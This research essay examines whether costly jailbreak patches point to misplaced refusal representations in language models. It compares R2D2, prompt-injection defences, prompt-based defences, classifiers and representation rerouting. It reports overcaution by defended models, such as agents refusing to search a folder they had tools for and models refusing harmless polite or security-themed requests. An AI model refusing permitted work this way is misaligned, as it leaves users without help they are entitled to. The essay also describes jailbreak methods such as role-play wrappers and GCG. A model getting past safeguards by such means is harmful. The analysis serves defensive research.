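# Is the cost of patching specific jailbreaks a sign of misplaced safety representations?

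## What is a jailbreak patch, and what would a misplaced safety representation be?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. Their developers then train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly. Once a jailbreak becomes known, the developer can patch it by changing the model, or the filters around it, so that this prompt and others like it stop working. Patches often have side effects, such as making the model worse at mathematics or coding, or causing it to refuse harmless questions.

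Some researchers work instead on the numbers a model computes internally, and report much smaller side effects. This contrast suggests that ordinary safety training may put refusal in the wrong place inside the model, and that patches have larger side effects because they have to build on that placement. This explanation is still unclear, because "wrong place" can mean at least three things.

### How a transformer processes a prompt

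Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The vectors that the layers update in this way are called the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers in the residual stream and the other numbers the model computes along the way.

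Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of models, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ−1) is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn is a set of attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then brings in information from those with high weight. In "How do I kill a Python process?", attention lets the vector at "process" take in information from "kill" and "Python". MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each token position separately. Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the earlier heads and MLPs have written. After the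 last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model represents any fact about a request, such as its being harmful, as a pattern within the vector at a particular layer and token position. That pattern is called a representation. It rarely consists of one neuron, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are often directions in the space of possible activations. One much-studied example is the refusal direction, whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition causes it. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can turn refusal on and off may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

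### How models learn to refuse, and how jailbreaks get past it

Models learn to refuse mostly in training that comes after the initial training to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's weights, the parameters that stay fixed while it runs, to make each refusal more probable. For a request x and a refusal with tokens y₁, y₂, …, they minimise −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

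All these methods use only text. None specifies which layer or feature should produce the refusal, so training can result in any internal arrangement that yields the right words, including one with a misplaced safety representation.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. The harmful intent stays the same, but a superficial change to the prompt makes the model less likely to refuse. The change is usually a wrapper, such as a role-play, a hypothetical or an instruction to ignore earlier rules. In one of their examples, a request for a phishing script becomes a request for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim.

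*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises an older analysis by Wei and colleagues, which gives two reasons why wrappers work. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for being helpful as well as safe, and a phrase like "for educational purposes" makes the model favour helping. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language and reasoning from far more text than it learns safety from, so it can understand an unusual prompt that its safety training never covered.

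### What a patch changes

The simplest patch is to fine-tune the model on prompts that use the jailbreak, paired with refusals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a version that needs no newly written answers. They record the model's response to a clean request, then train the model to give the same response when that request is wrapped in a jailbreak. Adversarial training goes further by running an automated attack during training to keep generating new jailbreaks.

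A developer can also patch a filter instead of the model. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks, generating many variants of the few examples seen, and fine-tuning a classifier that screens incoming prompts. Deployed filters can have several stages. In one system from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a probe that uses little compute monitors the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. The developer must also choose how cautious the filter should be. Anthropic gave its Claude Fable 5 model a wider safety margin than its other models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites that release as a case where defenders overcorrect and catch benign requests.

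Interventions on representations target the model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Representation rerouting fine-tunes the model so that the activations behind harmful output become orthogonal to what they were, while other activations are held fixed. Rerouting changes the weights, as an ordinary patch does, but its training target is a pattern of activations rather than a piece of text.

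### Two costs, and how researchers measure them

Capability cost is the loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding or task completion after a fix. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A fix can cause one without the other. For example, a filter outside the model can block a chemistry student's harmless question, but it cannot make the model worse at algebra. Fine-tuning can damage arithmetic without adding any refusals.

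Three tests of capability recur in this literature. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with 1,000 set aside for testing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories, including writing, role-play, reasoning and coding. Another language model grades the responses. *GATEAU* (2024) follows a procedure in which GPT-4 grades each turn from 1 to 10 and the model's score is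 the average.

These tests can miss damage. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench partly because benchmarks like MMLU could not effectively distinguish chat-trained models from the base models they were built from, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a patch did no harm. MMLU can also miss refusals entirely, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D, which gives the model no chance to decline. A model can decline on MT-Bench, and a refusal there may show up as lost capability. But small differences in MT-Bench scores mean little, because 80 conversations is a small sample and Zheng and colleagues found that model judges tend to favour longer answers.

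The usual test for over-refusal is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, all written with vocabulary that resembles that of unsafe prompts. Some use double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some involve a harmless target or setting, and some ask privacy questions about fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, mostly made by minimal edits such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe set is meant to catch models that score well by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Later users often search for stock refusal phrases instead, so XSTest figures from different papers are not always comparable.

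Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* as a larger, harder benchmark because newer models had begun to answer nearly all of XSTest. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five borderline requests, which resemble it but are harmless. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, plus 600 harmful prompts as a check. A subset of about 1,000 contains prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on it are high by construction and are a poor guide to how often users meet refusals in daily use. Up to about 2% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, by the paper's own estimate.

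Neither cost means much without the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Both costs can be zero simply because the patch doesn't block any attacks.

### The inference from cost to location

Set out in steps, the argument for misplacement runs as follows:

1. Training a model to resist particular jailbreaks is expensive in capability, over-refusal or both.
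2. Interventions on the model's internal representations achieve at least as much resistance at little cost.
3. Therefore ordinary safety training represents safety in the wrong place.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced representation rerouting, contains both premises. They write that defences against specific attacks bring capability penalties "usually proportional to gains in robustness", and that their own method brings almost none. They also come close to the conclusion, arguing that training on outputs creates refusal states inside the model but leaves the harmful states reachable for any prompt that gets past the refusal states.

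The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction from the premises. It also assumes that the high-cost and low-cost fixes differ in where they act and in nothing else that affects cost, but they usually differ in many other ways. For instance, rerouting's training objective includes a second term that penalises any change to the activations on a set of harmless text, while plain fine-tuning on refusals has no such term. If rerouting turns out to have a low cost, the reason could be this penalty rather than the choice to act on activations instead of words.

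### Three meanings of "wrong place"

Here, a safety representation is misplaced if it is encoded at a layer, token position or feature from which it cannot control harmful output without disturbing other behaviour, and only if a better place exists.

A safety representation may be misplaced by layer or by token position. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an "alignment depth problem" in which safety training teaches models to refuse in the opening words of an answer, so an attacker who gets past those words meets little resistance afterwards. If the model can stop a harmful answer only at its first few tokens, it has to decide from the prompt alone, before any harmful content exists. A patch can then add safety only by making the model more likely to refuse at that point, which could also make it refuse more harmless prompts. A similar problem can arise between layers. *Knowing without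 Acting* (2026) treats recognising harm and acting on it as separate signals, and a model could recognise harm well at one layer while refusal depends on a cruder signal at another.

The representation may track the wrong *feature*, so that refusal depends on a sign that tends to accompany harm instead of on harm itself. Röttger and colleagues call one form of this lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. An attack's wrapper can also become such a sign. Suppose a patch against the film-scene jailbreak teaches the model to refuse requests for film scenes with criminals in them. Screenwriters can no longer get help with those scenes, and the same phishing request succeeds again when someone presents it as a training exercise for bank staff.

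The feature may instead be *shared*, meaning that it tracks something involved in harmful answers but also needed for harmless work. For example, a direction that encodes how an attacker exploits a software flaw would also help the model fix that flaw, so suppressing it would stop the attack but also impair the repair. This counts as misplacement only if the model has another feature that separates the two uses, such as one for the user's intent, and safety training failed to use it.

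These meanings have different remedies. If the layer or position is wrong, a developer has to act elsewhere in the network, perhaps on the same feature. If the feature is wrong, the developer has to tie refusal to a better one, perhaps at the same layer. If harmless work also uses the feature, the developer has to find a part of it that harmless work does not use, or choose another feature.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

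The cost may come from the *training recipe*. Irpan and colleagues point out that developers often reuse fixed sets of answers from older and weaker models. Training a better model on those answers pulls its quality down towards theirs, an effect the researchers call capability staleness. Han and colleagues argue more generally that fine-tuning on fixed answers leads a model to memorise their surface forms, whereas on-policy training uses responses the current model produces. If the recipe is the cause, a better one should remove most of the cost, whichever part of the network it changes.

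Another possible cause is *shortcuts in the data*. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, separate a prompt's intent from its superficial cues, which include sensitive words like "exploit" and the formatting tokens around a chat message. In safety data both predict refusal, and the cues are easier to learn. Once a model can earn nearly full reward from the cues alone, little training signal remains to teach it intent. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) raises the same concern about harmless phrases. If harmful training requests often begin "Can you help me", those words can also come to trigger refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes the problem to the stock refusal statements in the training answers.

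This explanation is easy to confuse with the wrong-feature meaning of misplacement. A shortcut in the data is one possible cause of a wrong feature in the trained model. If shortcuts are the cause, adding harmless requests that contain the same cues should lower over-refusal, even if training still changes the same parts of the model. Training different parts of the model on the same flawed data should help much less.

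The last rival explanation is *real overlap* between harmful and harmless requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the more similarly a model treats two prompts, the more a training step on one changes its response to the other, so training it to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse borderline ones. This effect alone is compatible with misplacement, since a different layer might separate the two kinds of prompt better. Overlap is a rival explanation only when no layer could separate them. Anthropic notes that all security capabilities are dual use, and a defender and an attacker may send the same words and want the same answer. Nothing in the prompt then distinguishes them, so any given level of safety comes with some over-refusal.

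| Explanation | What should lower the cost | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Misplacement | Acting at another layer, token position or feature | New data or a new recipe that leaves refusal where it was |
| Training recipe | Fresh responses from the current model; a term that protects ordinary behaviour | Applying the old recipe at another layer |
| Shortcuts in the data | Harmless examples that share the cues of harmful ones | Moving the intervention with the data unchanged |
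| Real overlap | Accepting more successful attacks, or learning more about who is asking | Any change of location, recipe or data |

The explanations also account for different side effects. Shortcuts and overlap naturally explain over-refusal, but a poor training recipe better explains why a model would get worse at school arithmetic. A shared feature could produce both side effects, and should mainly harm the skills that use the feature. More than one explanation may hold for the same patched model.

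A fair test of misplacement would therefore change only the location. It would keep the data and training recipe the same and compare costs at equal attack success rates, since a weaker defence usually has a lower cost. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, use a similar method on a related question. They train the same base models with matched settings, keep the data as similar as the methods allow, and vary the training objective. Their design bears on whether the training recipe explains the cost. A test of misplacement would instead keep the objective fixed and vary the layer, token position or feature. If misplacement explains the cost, the cost should then fall.

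## How much capability do patches against particular attacks cost?

The best-known figures on how much capability patches remove come from much looser comparisons than that. Researchers compared a patched model with another model and reported the difference. The two models often differ substantially in other ways, so the patch may not account for the whole result.

### R2D2, a model trained against one attack

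R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is an early example and now mostly of historical interest. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained this 7-billion-parameter model to resist GCG, an automated attack that keeps swapping tokens in a prompt until the model becomes likely to begin a chosen harmful answer. Generating a single attack prompt took about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, which was too slow to make new ones at every training step, so the team kept a pool of 180. At each of 500 steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool, improved each with five more rounds of GCG against the current model, and then trained the model on them. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

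The training minimised a sum of three terms:

L = −log(1 − f(t | x)) − log f(r | x) + L_SFT

Here f gives the model's probabilities, x is the attack prompt, t is the harmful text the attack aims for, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful text less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations, which the team included to keep the model useful. This third term gave R2D2 some protection for ordinary behaviour, but it used fixed texts rather than the model's own responses.

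Zou and colleagues later compared R2D2 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, a general-purpose chat model of the same size. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 88.7% of the time against the Mistral model. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.60 for the Mistral model, and averaged 61.2 on standard benchmarks, compared with 65.4. Some of the protection carried over to attacks that R2D2 had not been trained on. AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded 21.1% of the time against R2D2 and 93.4% against the Mistral model. For jailbreaks written by people, the figures were 14.2% and 77.4%. But TAP-Transfer, in which a language model rewrites the request in fluent English, succeeded 68.7% of the time against R2D2, compared with 85.8% against the Mistral model. On these figures, the patch greatly reduced capability and gave broad but uneven protection.

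But the two models differ in more than the patch. Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 from Mistral's base model, which had no chat training, and gave it supervised fine-tuning only. They note that this makes it hard to compare with Zephyr 7B, a model from the same codebase that also went through preference optimisation and scored 7.34. Isolating the patch's effect would require a model given the same supervised fine-tuning but no attacks, which neither comparison includes. Some of the 1.6-point gap may come from R2D2's lack of preference training.

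Even the size of the gap is in doubt. Mazeika and colleagues, who conclude that their training preserved general performance, give Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 an MT-Bench score of 6.5, while the other paper gives it 7.60. R2D2 scores 6.0 in both papers, so the apparent drop is 0.5 points in the first and 1.6 in the second.

The evidence that R2D2 refuses too much is firmer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that R2D2 refuses "Tell me a story" but answers "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but answers a polite one. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse commands. These refusals clearly depend on the wrong feature, and the training data is enough to explain why.

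Common benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that indicate to a model that a user is speaking to it. R2D2 looks capable in that setting, but it refuses heavily when the template is present, as it would be in real use. MT-Bench does use the template, but Xhonneux and colleagues think that differences in phrasing let R2D2 look useful there too.

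### What happens as the training gets stronger

Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a kind of adversarial training that gives better evidence of a trade-off than R2D2 does. Their attack directly shifts the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input, each by at most a distance ε, instead of searching through possible words as GCG does. This cut the computation for training by a factor of 299.

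They then trained seven versions of Gemma, a small Google model, with different values of ε and a second setting, β. With a smaller β, training requires a bigger shift in the odds from the harmful answer to the refusal. Larger ε and smaller β both made the model harder to attack with GCG and lowered its MMLU score. The results ranged from a model that was very robust but had no remaining usefulness to one that did slightly better than the original on MMLU but was easier to attack.

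These models share their starting point and their general method, so the trade-off is unlikely to be an artefact of the comparison. But it is weak evidence about misplacement, because both settings make training change the same weights more strongly, and a model that ends up far from its starting weights may lose knowledge regardless of where it represents safety.

The capability lost for a given amount of robustness also depends on the training objective. Xhonneux and colleagues compared two versions of their training. One had a term in its objective for harmless conversations, as R2D2 did. The other used no such data and instead measured its shift in odds against the original model. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the second version stopped every attack in their main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. It lost no more on common benchmarks than the first version did and refused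 fewer harmless requests, so changing the objective improved both robustness and usefulness.

### Defended agents that cannot do their jobs

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports the most dramatic recent figures. It studies agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, for instance to read files or transfer money. The attack is prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The user is innocent, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user wants something harmful. The agent should usually ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the task, so refusing is often a failure in itself. The results bear on jailbreak patches by analogy, because in both cases developers fine-tune a model on attacks paired with the responses they want.

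Li and Zhao gave each model 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, with a limit of ten steps. They tested three defences. StruQ uses delimiters and fine-tuning to teach the model to treat instructions and outside data as separate. SecAlign uses preference optimisation to favour safe responses over ones that obey injected instructions. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

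| Starting model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

When the SecAlign version of Llama was asked to find a quarterly report in a documents folder, it replied that it could not work with files, although the prompt had given it the tools. The agent software treats such a refusal as a recoverable error and prompts the model again, and the model keeps refusing until it runs out of steps. With SecAlign, Mistral ran out of steps on 99% of tasks.

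Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcut learning, arguing that the defended models learned surface signs of an attack rather than what makes an instruction a threat. Their best evidence is a set of 61 harmless technical texts that contain words like "override" and "bypass". Llama with StruQ refused 43 of them. Llama with SecAlign refused only one of the 30 texts on general topics but 14 of the 31 on security, so it seems to respond to security vocabulary combined with a trigger word.

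However, a keyword shortcut does not explain the failures at the first step, when the model has seen no outside content and a request to find a quarterly report contains no suspicious word. The model must have learned something broader, such as refusing when a prompt offers it tools. The training data may be the cause. In the sample that Li and Zhao print, a file contains an injected command and the user asks what is in the file. The preferred answer declines to follow the command but does not do what the user asked. But SecAlign's developers originally described the preferred answer as one that responds to the user's legitimate instruction. A model trained on such examples could well learn to refuse too often.

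Meta SecAlign lost only one percentage point, or one task out of 97, but this compares it with Llama-3-8B, while Meta built it on Llama-3.1-8B. In another run, which marked tool outputs as untrusted, Meta SecAlign completed 89.7% of the tasks, more than the undefended Llama-3-8B. If the undefended Llama-3.1-8B performs about as well as Llama-3-8B, a carefully made defence of this type barely reduces agents' capability, but if it performs much better, the defence causes a loss that the table doesn't show.

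The StruQ result for Llama is odder, because the model made a valid first move on only 22 tasks yet completed 78, 40 of them within two steps. At least 18 tasks must therefore have started with an invalid step and ended by the second, leaving one step to do the work and report the result. Li and Zhao checked that stray formatting tags did not cause the invalid actions. Even so, either the first-move measure or the completion measure probably doesn't measure what its name suggests, and the claim that defence training destroys basic competence relies heavily on the first-move measure.

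Their security results have a different weakness. Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not. They intended the set to show what kinds of failure exist, so it cannot show how common those failures are. Undefended Llama refused 82.7% of the attacks and the SecAlign version 26.7%, but this difference does not establish that the defence made the model less safe.

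### Defences that leave the weights alone

Developers can also defend a model without training it, by adding instructions to the prompt, rewriting the user's message or screening inputs and outputs. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such defences on six open models and measured accuracy, over-refusal and running cost. The table below shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The column for ordinary requests uses real user messages from the Open Assistant dataset, and the law questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

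| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | GSM8K | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 31% |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6.0% | 2.8% | 81% | 9% |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 30% |
| Self-Reminder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 48% | 9% |

The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, including the gibberish that GCG produces. It doesn't lower benchmark scores, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a default for general assistants. That recommendation is strange, because the filter refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests on all six models. Benchmark scores probably didn't reflect this because benchmark questions are written more tidily than many real messages.

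LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks responses, cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro law questions from 31% to 9%. The questions have up to ten options, so 9% is about what guessing would give. LlamaGuard doesn't change Llama's weights, so it can't have removed any legal knowledge. It presumably blocked the answers, and later versions of LlamaGuard list specialised legal and medical advice as a hazard. Over-refusal can therefore lower a capability score and be mistaken for lost knowledge.

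Self-Reminder, which only adds a safety instruction to the prompt, lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 33 points. Another instruction-based defence, PriorityGoal, lowered the same model's score from 81% to 8%, and the model accepted more unsafe requests than before. These cases matter for the misplacement argument because a few added sentences caused losses as large as any in this literature, without changing where the model represents anything.

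The same defence can also degrade one model much more than another. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, left Llama's GSM8K score unchanged but cut Mistral's from 55% to 1%. With this defence, Mistral also refused 81% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

Zhang and colleagues measured safety on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which ask for harmful things directly, so their results cannot show how much jailbreak resistance each defence adds relative to the capability it sacrifices. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a self-reminder against real jailbreaks, and attack success on Mistral-7B fell from 50% to 10%. However, they used only 20 prompts and an automatic judge with known faults, and they did not check whether the reminder made the model refuse harmless requests.

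### Trained filters

Purpose-trained filters do much better. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested a way to patch one attack at a time without changing the model. After learning from a single example of each jailbreak strategy, the system cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on the kinds of jailbreaks it had seen and more than 15 on unfamiliar variants.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers target whole topics rather than known attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a language model to generate training examples from the list in many styles and languages, then trained one classifier on prompts and another on responses. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal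 jailbreak, a single prompt strategy that works on nearly any forbidden question. But it refused 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too high a rate for practical use.

The next version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, it cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past this version on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Reducing over-refusal had probably made the system somewhat less robust, though the two trials also differed in who took part and what they had to achieve.

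In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), the two-stage filter that starts with a probe on the model's activations refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single strong classifier that reads every exchange in full. The refusal rate fell by most of an order of magnitude over about a year as the researchers kept working on the same problem, so the earlier rate did not reflect a fixed tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

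Developers now depend on such filters for the topics that worry them most. Anthropic has run classifiers for these weapons on its strongest models since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI put a two-stage monitor for dangerous biology on its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies still train their models to refuse, with the filters as a further layer.

The low refusal rates depend on the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, and fewer have a good reason to want production details, so a filter can block the subject without many users noticing. Computer security is harder to filter because defenders and attackers regularly ask for the same things. A filter that has to be cautious blocks more benign requests, which is why CNAS criticised the wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5.

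### Does robustness itself cost accuracy?

An older argument that such losses in capability are unavoidable comes from research on image classifiers. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to these changes but usually less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a simple model in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

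Suppose a classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. The reliable feature equals y 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches y only about 51% of the time. The average of the weak features also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

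Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06. This is far too little to flip x₁ from +1 to −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier then goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, which is about five points less accurate than the averaging classifier when there is no attack.

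Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. An attacked input of class +1 usually has x₁ = +1 and weak features that look like class −1. Ordinary inputs of class −1 look exactly the same in the one case in 20 when x₁ has the wrong sign, so the classifier has to give both the same label. To stay 99% accurate, it can make very few mistakes on the ordinary ones, which means it must get most of the attacked ones wrong.

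The theoretical model fits the decision to refuse fairly well. Let y be whether a request is harmful, let the weak features be the many cues in its wording, and let x₁ be the language model's estimate of the user's intent. Someone writing a jailbreak changes the wording but not the intent. To resist this, the language model must give up cues that help on ordinary requests, and if its estimate of intent is imperfect, it will refuse some harmless requests or answer some harmful ones.

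How much it must lose depends entirely on p, the probability that x₁ is right. If p were 99.9%, a classifier could rely on x₁ alone and lose almost nothing, and the bound for a 99% accurate classifier would exceed 100% and rule nothing out. The theorem therefore leaves open whether safety must greatly reduce capability. That depends on whether some sign of harm is both accurate and hard for an attacker to fake. The refusal rates of the newest filters suggest that such a sign nearly exists for weapons of mass destruction, but for dual-use security questions the prompt may not contain one.

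The argument doesn't extend well to capability. The toy classifier has one task and loses performance only on that task, so it gives no reason to expect that a model which refuses more robustly should get worse at arithmetic or tool use. If patched models do lose those skills, the cause must be something else, such as the training recipe or features that refusal shares with other tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues point to another difference. An attack on an image classifier makes a small change that preserves the image's meaning, and the defence is to make the network's response smoother. An attacker on a language model can write any prompt, and the defence is to restrict what the model will produce. This greater freedom helps the attacker, but the defender no longer has to judge the prompt correctly, because the defender can check the answer. However the attacker disguises the request, the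 attack succeeds only if the answer contains usable harmful content. Codes and ciphers can hide even that content, which is one reason to have a classifier read the prompt and the answer together.

The theorem also concerns classifiers that withstand every small change to their input, and a patch against one attack provides far less robustness than that. R2D2 learned to rely on a new weak cue, the grammar of a command, rather than replacing weak cues with a reliable one. Anyone can change that grammar by saying "could you please".

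## Is representation rerouting cheaper than training on refusals?

Representation rerouting is meant to prevent harmful answers regardless of how a prompt is worded. Zou and colleagues, who call the general approach circuit breaking, argue that a model uses much the same internal representation to produce a harmful answer, whichever prompt elicits it. If these representations are distinct from the ones behind harmless answers, disrupting them should stop many attacks with little effect on harmless answers.

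### How rerouting works

Rerouting needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers written by an uncensored model. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change, which includes harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset and the prompts from XSTest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so for this model the team removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept the answers. Otherwise, training might have rerouted the activations for refusing instead of those for harmful content. The team also added refusals to Llama's retain set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

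At each step, the team runs these texts through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training, then compares the activations at layers 10 and 20. On harmful text, the loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h′))

where h is the original activation, h′ is the new one and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The loss is therefore 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle or wider. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

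L_retain = ‖h − h′‖₂

The training minimises a weighted sum, with weights that change over time. At step t of T, it is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

At the start of training, all the weight is on the rerouting loss, which disrupts harmful activations. Weight gradually shifts to the loss that keeps harmless activations in place, until both have a weight of α/2 at the last step. Training takes only 150 steps of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one chip. Neither loss trains the model to write anything in particular instead of the harmful answer, and a rerouted model often starts that answer and then lapses into gibberish.

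Rerouting could cause side effects by moving harmless representations along with harmful ones, as an example in two dimensions shows. Suppose the original model represents a harmful answer as h = (3, 4). Moving it to (4, 3) gives a cosine with h of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the loss has barely fallen. Moving it to (4, −3) gives (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A quarter-turn clockwise does this, but it also moves a nearby harmless activation from (3, 3.5) to (3.5, −3), about 6.5 units away.

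The model could instead move only the harmful point, but it would then have to increase the distance between the two points about thirteenfold, from 0.5 units to about 6.6. Training encourages this only if the retain set contains points like (3, 3.5). If the set contains only conversations about cooking and history, whose activations may lie far away, the retain loss can stay low while borderline requests move along with the harmful ones.

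### The original results

Zou and colleagues rerouted two models and compared each with its original version.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K | 42.9% | 44.1% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
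| Average over plain requests and nine attacks | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

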